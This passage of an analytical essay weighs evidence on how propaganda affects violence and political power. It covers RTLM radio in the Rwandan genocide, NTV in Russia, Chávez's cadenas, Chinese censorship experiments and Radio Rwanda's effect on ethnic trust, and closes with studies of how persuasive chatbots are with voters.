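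These figures count people prosecuted, not people killed. Yanagizawa-Drott calculates that RTLM caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths if deaths were proportional to prosecutions, but he calls that assumption speculative. The true share of deaths could be well above a tenth, because militias and other armed groups probably did most of the killing and radio had its largest effect on them. It could also be lower, because killers usually attacked in groups, with an average of 116 people, and one more person in such a group may not have meant one more victim.

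### How firm the estimates are

Better reception might have led to more prosecutions for reasons unrelated to RTLM's message. After the genocide, for instance, the new Tutsi-led government used the national station, Radio Rwanda, and its broadcasts might have encouraged witnesses to come forward. Yanagizawa-Drott ran a placebo test and found that Radio Rwanda reception had no significant effect on prosecutions. RTLM's effect remained when he included both stations.

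The placebo test is reassuring but not very powerful, because the confidence interval for Radio Rwanda's effect on total violence extends almost as high as the estimate for RTLM. According to Human Rights Watch, Radio Rwanda had also tried to provoke massacres in March 1992 by falsely warning that Tutsi were about to murder Hutu leaders in the Bugesera region. But during the genocide it was much less extreme than RTLM, and internal power struggles left it largely inactive in the first weeks.

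A better check uses a survey of about 2,400 households from 1999 and 2000 instead of court records. Women reported how many of their children had died. More had died in villages with better RTLM reception, but only among families who had lived in the same village during the genocide. The effect was mainly on sons, which fits the fact that the killers targeted men and boys more than women and girls. The survey does not record why or when the children died, but it is hard to see how bias in the courts could produce this pattern.

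Errors in predicted reception could create a false spillover. If the model wrongly predicts no signal in a village, good reception nearby makes it more likely that the village had one, so the estimated effect of neighbors' reception includes some of the effect of the village's own reception. Field tests of the engineering model suggest that about 80% of the variation in its predictions reflects real differences in reception. Yanagizawa-Drott calculates that errors of that size, with no true spillover, would produce a coefficient of about 0.16 on neighbors' reception. The actual estimate is 2.04, and its 95% confidence interval begins at 0.53.

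Another weakness of the spillover estimate is that it depends on only 4% of the variation in neighboring villages' reception. A village's commune, terrain and own reception together explain the other 96%.

The results for individual violence are significant only at the 10% level. Dropping the most violent 1% of villages hardly changes the main results, which use the logarithm of prosecutions, but it has more effect when the equation uses the number itself. The total of 51,000 should therefore be treated with caution, because a few very violent villages contribute much more to a national count than to an average percentage change.

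### Reception and listening

Gordon Danning makes the most detailed criticism in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). He argues that reception is a poor guide to exposure. Adena and colleagues could check their German signal map against radio subscriptions, but no figures exist on who listened to RTLM, so nobody can calculate a persuasion rate for it.

A village with a radio signal over a tenth of its area might have had almost as many listeners as one with a signal over half, because people could listen away from home. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and in other people's houses. Many farmed on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys, and farmers elsewhere in Africa commonly took radios to the fields. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard.

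Danning also points out that 34% of households owned a radio, while only about 20% of people had RTLM reception. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people also bought radios to hear Radio Rwanda, which reached 86% of the average village's area.

If listening varied less than reception, Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates are inaccurate, but that does not explain why he found an effect. Random errors in measuring exposure usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Errors would produce a false effect only if they were correlated with the violence, for example if the villages that seemed to have the best reception were more violent for another reason.

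Danning then tests whether reception helps predict violence. He repeatedly fits Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and uses it to rank the rest. The model ranks the village with more prosecutions higher in 64.4% of pairs. When he removes RTLM reception from the model, the figure is 64.5%. Danning concludes that either reception does not measure listening well or listening did not increase participation.

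But we should expect little improvement even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right. Differences between communes explain 72% of the variation in reception. Within a commune, reception typically differs by only about 12 percentage points, which by his estimates would change prosecutions by about 6%. The number of prosecutions varies so much from village to village that a 6% difference hardly helps to rank them. Danning's test shows that RTLM does not explain why some villages were much more violent than others, but it is a poor test of whether RTLM had any effect.

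His comment on the spillovers is harder to answer. Gacaca courts tried people where they had committed the crime, not where they lived. RTLM sometimes announced where particular people were hiding, and militia members may have gone to the next village to find them. The courts would then have recorded more militia violence there even if nobody from that village had joined in. Some of the 16,000 people attributed to spillovers may therefore be listeners who killed away from home.

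Danning also cites a 2017 study by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. Her comparison leaves out the differences between neighboring villages that Yanagizawa-Drott relies on. It could also be skewed by regional differences, which he was trying to avoid. The north had better reception, but it had less killing for reasons unrelated to radio, because fewer Tutsi lived there and the rebels advanced from there. Still, if spillovers were as large as he estimates, one might expect some sign of them in the commune data.

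Danning accepts that some RTLM broadcasts helped people who were already killing to find victims, but he doubts that the broadcasts turned ordinary people into killers. He makes this argument in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, written for FIRE, the American free-speech group that employed him.

### What the perpetrators said

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus reports on interviews in 2002 with 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most had joined after someone asked or ordered them to in person, usually an official, a local leader or a group of violent men going from house to house. They also spoke of wartime fear, threats from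 other Hutu, revenge and the chance to loot.

Straus also questions the timing. Most of the killing took place before early May, whereas the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. But only four of the 34 transcripts he examined are known to come from the period when most people died, so we know little about what RTLM was broadcasting then. The station's range is also in dispute. A radio technician told the tribunal that the Mount Muhe transmitter was weaker than the one in Kigali, but Yanagizawa-Drott used government figures that list it as ten times as powerful.

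The interviews and the village data are more consistent than this suggests. The share who said that radio had led them to take part, 15%, is not far from Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10%. They were also more likely than the others to have led attacks and to have committed more violence, which fits his finding that RTLM accounts for a much larger share of militia violence than of individual violence. Interviews would also miss most spillovers, because a man recruited at his door by a militia leader would not mention the radio, even if the leader had acted because of it. But the militia leaders may have listened to RTLM because they already held extreme views, as Straus notes.

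Straus concludes that RTLM encouraged some hardliners and helped them gain the upper hand, but did not cause the genocide. He held this view after Yanagizawa-Drott's study appeared. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) describes the effects as "conditional and marginal".

Even on Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates, nine-tenths of the participants would have taken part without RTLM. His calculation also assumes that the organizers would not have replaced the station, for example by making more use of Radio Rwanda. Still, a tenth of the participants was a great many people. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers, asked other countries to jam RTLM. The American defense department estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million, and the State Department decided against it, partly out of concern for Rwanda's sovereignty and free speech.

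### Taking part without being fooled

Some of what RTLM told its listeners was true. The new government wanted Tutsi dead and would not punish people who killed them or stole their property. Refusing to take part was dangerous, because soldiers and militias killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. RTLM's close ties to the government made it a reliable source on these points, so a listener exercising open vigilance would have had good reason to believe it. That listener could then have joined an attack out of greed or fear, without thinking any worse of Tutsi than before.

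Mercier's general account is compatible with this. Traditions of Conflict reports his view that national propaganda may signal the power of the state without convincing people of its message. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people change their minds more sensibly when talking to people they know, because they can exchange arguments. The importance of in-person recruitment fits this only partly, since a visit from armed men involves little or no exchange of arguments.

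RTLM also told lies, above all that Hutu had to kill Tutsi civilians in self-defense. If those lies drew in people who had not already believed something similar, that would be evidence against Mercier. But many listeners may have been inclined to believe them because Rwandan schools had taught a history based on ethnic stereotypes.

Prosecutions cannot show which of these messages mattered. RTLM may have informed people that they could kill and loot with impunity, frightened them into taking part, or made them hate Tutsi more. It may also have helped them coordinate, since joining an attack is safer when many others do, and listeners knew that others had heard the same broadcasts. An earlier version of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, whose abstract appears in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, models RTLM as a public signal about the value of violence. All these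 explanations predict more prosecutions where reception was better.

Yanagizawa-Drott's other results give only limited evidence about how the broadcasts increased violence. Militia violence rose sharply once a large part of a village had reception, as one would expect if radio helped people coordinate, but the estimates are imprecise. RTLM had about half as much effect where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. He suggests that educated people could compare the broadcasts with independent newspapers, though they may also have been more skeptical of what they heard.

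RTLM had less effect on individual violence where Tutsi made up a larger share of the population. Attacking Tutsi may have seemed riskier in those places, which would suggest that attackers acted more from calculation than from hatred. Hutu there may also have known more Tutsi personally, and so had better reason to disbelieve what RTLM said about them.

The German study found that broadcasts backfired in less anti-Semitic towns, which is evidence that listeners were responding to more than a promise of impunity. Yanagizawa-Drott can't make the same comparison in Rwanda because he has no comparable measure of how hostile each village was before the broadcasts. Even individual perpetrators may not have been able to separate their motives. *RTLM propaganda* (2010) quotes one man, interviewed by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld, who said that killing was easier with orders from the authorities,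 no fear of consequences and the right conditioning, which he said came from the radio and from advice. To find out whether RTLM changed what people believed about Tutsi, researchers would need surveys of the same listeners before and after the broadcasts, and Straus notes that no such study exists.

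## Whether propaganda keeps rulers in power

RTLM had one of the largest effects ever measured for a broadcaster, but the government it served lost power within four months. The rebels took Kigali in July 1994 and the hardliners fled. Making a ruler hard to remove is different from moving votes or mobilizing attackers for a few weeks. It takes years, and nobody can compare a dictatorship with the same dictatorship without its state television. Researchers instead identify ways media might protect a ruler and test each one separately.

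| Route | How it protects the ruler | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing convictions | People come to approve of the ruler or of what the ruler stands for | Private attitudes shift, and stay shifted when the broadcasts stop |
| Hiding bad news | People never learn of failures or alternatives | Opinions of the ruler worsen once people read uncensored news |
| Displaying strength | Opponents conclude that resistance is hopeless | People think the state stronger and protest less, but like it no better |
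| Coordination | Supporters act together, while each opponent feels alone | People change their beliefs about what others think, and act accordingly |

A landslide for the ruler is compatible with every row of this table, so election results alone reveal little.

### One independent channel in Russia

When Russians elected a parliament in December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya compared areas with and without the signal. They argue that, after controlling for local characteristics, which areas had the signal was largely accidental. They estimate that NTV cut the vote for the government's party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and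 lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

The persuasion rate for the message "do not vote for the government party" was 65%, far above the 6% to 20% in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey. The rate is high partly because the message could persuade only people who would otherwise have voted for Unity. Unity won about 23% of the vote and, on this estimate, would have won about 32% without NTV. The loss of 8.9 points is more than a quarter of those potential Unity voters, including the ones who never watched NTV. The German broadcasts against extremists in 1930 had a high rate for the same reason. Unity was also only a few months old, so few voters can have had firm views about it.

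The result suggests that a government gains a good deal by silencing a rival broadcaster, even if its own broadcasts convince nobody. But NTV did not stop Vladimir Putin, the prime minister who backed Unity, from winning the presidency three months later. In April 2001 the gas company Gazprom, whose largest shareholder was the state, took over the channel. The 1999 estimate does not show how many votes an independent NTV would have taken from Putin in later elections, when voters knew him much better.

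### Viewers who turned Chávez off

Rulers who control broadcasting still need an audience. Hugo Chávez, president of Venezuela from 1999 until his death in 2013, made every broadcast channel carry certain government programs live. Venezuelans called these programs *cadenas*, or chains. By one estimate, the government aired 1,731 of them between 1999 and June 2008, more than 1,000 hours in all. *The Limits of Propaganda* (Knight and Tribin 2017) uses them as a natural experiment because they came without warning. Using television ratings from 2006 and 2007, the paper compares the audience for each cadena with the audience for the news program that the cadena interrupted.

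During a cadena, the audience typically fell by about 29% on opposition channels, hardly changed on moderate channels, and rose by about 22% on the government's own channel. Some of this gap may not be political, because private channels also did worse than the government's channel when a cadena interrupted entertainment. But opposition and moderate channels did about equally badly in those cases, and opposition channels did worse only when the cadena interrupted the news, which people choose partly for its slant.

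Cable channels did not have to carry cadenas. After RCTV, an opposition channel, moved to cable in July 2007, its ratings rose by 69% during cadenas, and those of its news programs rose by 171%. People who could not afford cable could avoid cadenas only by turning off the television. Knight and Tribin conclude that these viewers saw a disproportionate amount of propaganda, especially if they already leaned toward the government.

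Knight and Tribin then built a model of viewers' choices to estimate how much propaganda opposition supporters avoided. In the simulation, which covers women in two large cities, 9.8% of opposition supporters watch a cadena. If nobody could switch channels or turn off the set, 22.5% would. Knight and Tribin assumed, rather than measured, a persuasion rate of 13%, the middle of DellaVigna and Gentzkow's range. At that rate, a cadena converts 1.3% of the opposition instead of 2.9%. The assumed rate probably overstates how many people Chávez persuaded, since much of that range comes from studies of long exposure and the audience here saw a single program.

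Even so, the simulated gain for the government is only 0.6 percentage points of the vote, which would change the margin by 1.2 points if those votes came from the opposition. Chávez won re-election in 2006 by about 26 points. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, won in 2013 by 1.5 points, slightly more than that change.

Cadenas could also help the government without converting anyone. Some viewers who turned off the set during a cadena did not come back when it ended, so fewer opposition supporters watched opposition news for several programs afterwards. The calculation also leaves out existing supporters, whom Chávez may have wanted to keep loyal or bring out to vote.

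Chávez's harsher measure seems to have worked less well. In May 2007 the government refused to renew RCTV's broadcasting license, and a pro-government channel replaced it overnight. *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability* (Knight and Tribin, 2022) found that viewers moved to Globovisión, the only opposition channel left. Support for Chávez then fell in places that could receive Globovisión, relative to places that could not. That December he narrowly lost a referendum on changing the constitution, though he stayed in office. Censorship that leaves one outlet open may be worse for a ruler than no censorship, but a government that can close every outlet can avoid this problem.

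### News that students did not look for

China's government blocks many foreign news sites, but the block is easy to get around with tools that are free or cost at most $25 a month. Only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether price and inconvenience kept the others away. They recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a random selection of them free uncensored access for 18 months. For four months they also gave some of these students small rewards for visiting Western news sites.

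Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students never used the tool, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. But the students who had received rewards kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. The rewarded students also came to trust foreign news more, knew more about events that domestic media had left out, expected slower economic growth, were less satisfied with the government and more often wanted its institutions to change. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these measures combined and found that access with rewards moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

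This is strong evidence that hiding bad news protects a government's reputation. It partly fits Mercier's view, because the students changed their minds after months with sources that had earned their trust. But they knew that their news was censored and still could not fully correct for it, so open vigilance is not much use when information is withheld.

It is less clear whether any of this threatens the government. The students became more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan on protesting. The news also didn't travel far. If one student knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang put these figures into a simple model and found that free access for many more students would still leave most of them uninformed. If every student also got the encouragement, news would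 eventually reach the whole student population. The model makes the large assumption that the government's response stays fixed, but a government that saw this happening would presumably tighten the block.

### Ethnic trust in Rwanda after the genocide

The best case that propaganda can change convictions comes from Rwanda, where RTLM had broadcast. Since the genocide, Paul Kagame's Tutsi-led government has used schools, compulsory community work and Radio Rwanda to promote the message that there are only Rwandans. The government also jails people for "genocide ideology", and critics argue that Rwandans only pretend that ethnicity no longer matters to them.

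Blouin and Mukand (*Erasing Ethnicity?*, 2019) tested whether the change was real. In 2013 and 2014 they worked with 438 people from 52 villages, including some where hills blocked Radio Rwanda's signal. They could not ask people whether they were Hutu or Tutsi, so they inferred ethnicity from eligibility for a genocide survivors' fund, which is open only to Tutsi.

In one test, people saw photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men, each paired with a neutral statement, and later had to match the statements to the faces from memory. Someone who sorts people by ethnicity will tend to confuse one Tutsi with another. On average, 86% of mistakes were between men of the same ethnic group, and the share was 10 to 13 percentage points lower in villages with reception. People there were also 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose partners from the other group for a shared task.

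The most telling test used a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to entrust to a partner. In private, offers to partners from the other group were 47% higher in villages that received Radio Rwanda than in villages that didn't, while offers within a group were no different. Other participants played in public. In villages without reception, their offers were over 25% higher than private ones, which looks like the pretense that the critics describe. Public and private offers were about the same in villages with reception.

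Fear doesn't easily explain that, since it should matter least when nobody is watching. The size of the effect is more doubtful, because the 47% corresponds to more than one standard deviation, which is very large for a radio station, and 52 villages is a small sample. Blouin and Mukand control for RTLM's former coverage and for genocide prosecutions, but villages behind hills may differ in other ways.

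The study measured trust between ethnic groups, not support for Kagame. A government drawn from a minority has an obvious interest in making ethnicity matter less, so the broadcasts may well have made its rule safer, but that is an inference. Many survivors of the genocide also had reason to welcome the message. Propaganda that persuades people against their interests is harder to explain with Mercier's account, and these broadcasts may not be an example of it.

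### Why pay for propaganda that nobody believes?

If propaganda rarely convinces, skeptics have to explain why dictators spend so much on it. Mercier suggests that it may advertise the state's power, according to Traditions of Conflict. The political scientist Haifeng Huang developed this idea in "Propaganda as Signaling" (2015). Only a strong state can afford to fill every screen and classroom with material that people find tedious or absurd, and make them sit through it, so the material is evidence of strength whether or not anyone believes it.

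Huang surveyed Chinese college students, who must take courses in political education. Students more exposed to the courses' messages were no more satisfied with the government, but they thought it better able to keep control and were less willing to take part in dissent. Exposure was not random, so some of the difference may be that cautious students pay more attention in class. Huang (2018) later found that crude propaganda can worsen people's opinion of the government and still make them less willing to protest. In his view, the ruler gains stability now but loses legitimacy over time.

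Propaganda may also work through what people believe about each other. Suppose 60% of a city's residents dislike the ruler, and would each join a protest if they thought at least half the city agreed. If the evening news leads them to think only 30% do, they all stay home, even though the news has changed nobody's opinion of the ruler. Huang and Cruz (2022), in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, conclude from an experiment that propaganda can control dissent better through these beliefs about others than by influencing individuals directly. Mercier thinks people overestimate how gullible others are. If he is right, that mistake alone can keep a dictator's opponents from protesting.

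None of this supports the claim that propaganda converts the masses, but a dictator doesn't need it to. Once a ruler has jailed the opposition and closed its newspapers, he needs only enough people to stay home, and deterring them from protesting works as well as persuading them. Mercier can reply that propaganda deters people only because there are real police behind it. The disagreement is then about how much propaganda adds to the fear that the police would inspire anyway. Huang's surveys suggest that it adds something, but they record what people say they would do, not whether governments last longer.

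The finding may also not hold in less stable autocracies. *A difficult test for hard propaganda*, a study set in Maduro's Venezuela, points out that earlier evidence came from relatively stable ones such as China. Where a government is visibly struggling, people have more reason to doubt its show of strength.

Researchers call propaganda meant to intimidate "hard" and propaganda meant to please or persuade "soft". China has recently put more soft propaganda into music, films, games and short videos. In *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu (2025) find that its volume rose sharply, but people did not engage with it more or feel more attached to the government. Mercier would predict this result, though it doesn't show what the same people would have thought if they had had rival videos to watch. Talgatova (2026) reviews the field in *Information Control in Autocracies* and concludes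 that researchers still do not know how censorship and propaganda affect public opinion or the stability of governments in the long term.

### Chatbots and voters

Mercier extended his argument to artificial intelligence in 2023, when he, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown, mainly because its spread is limited by how many people want it, not by how much of it exists. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes reaching people from convincing them. Its first experiment tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees reserved for state residents. About 5,200 Americans either talked to a chatbot that argued for the policy, watched a video of a teacher arguing for it, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the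 teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points. On a broader index of attitudes to immigrants, a little over half the effect remained after five weeks. In a second experiment on three issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

These are large effects by the standards of campaign research, but the participants were paid for their attention. Including the cost of getting voters' attention, Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with chatbots, compared with $100 with ordinary campaigning. They judged in May 2025 that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat, because campaigns could not easily get large numbers of voters to talk to one. They expect the risk to grow as models improve and more people use them. The models they tested date from October 2024 and February 2025, and today's are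 far more capable.
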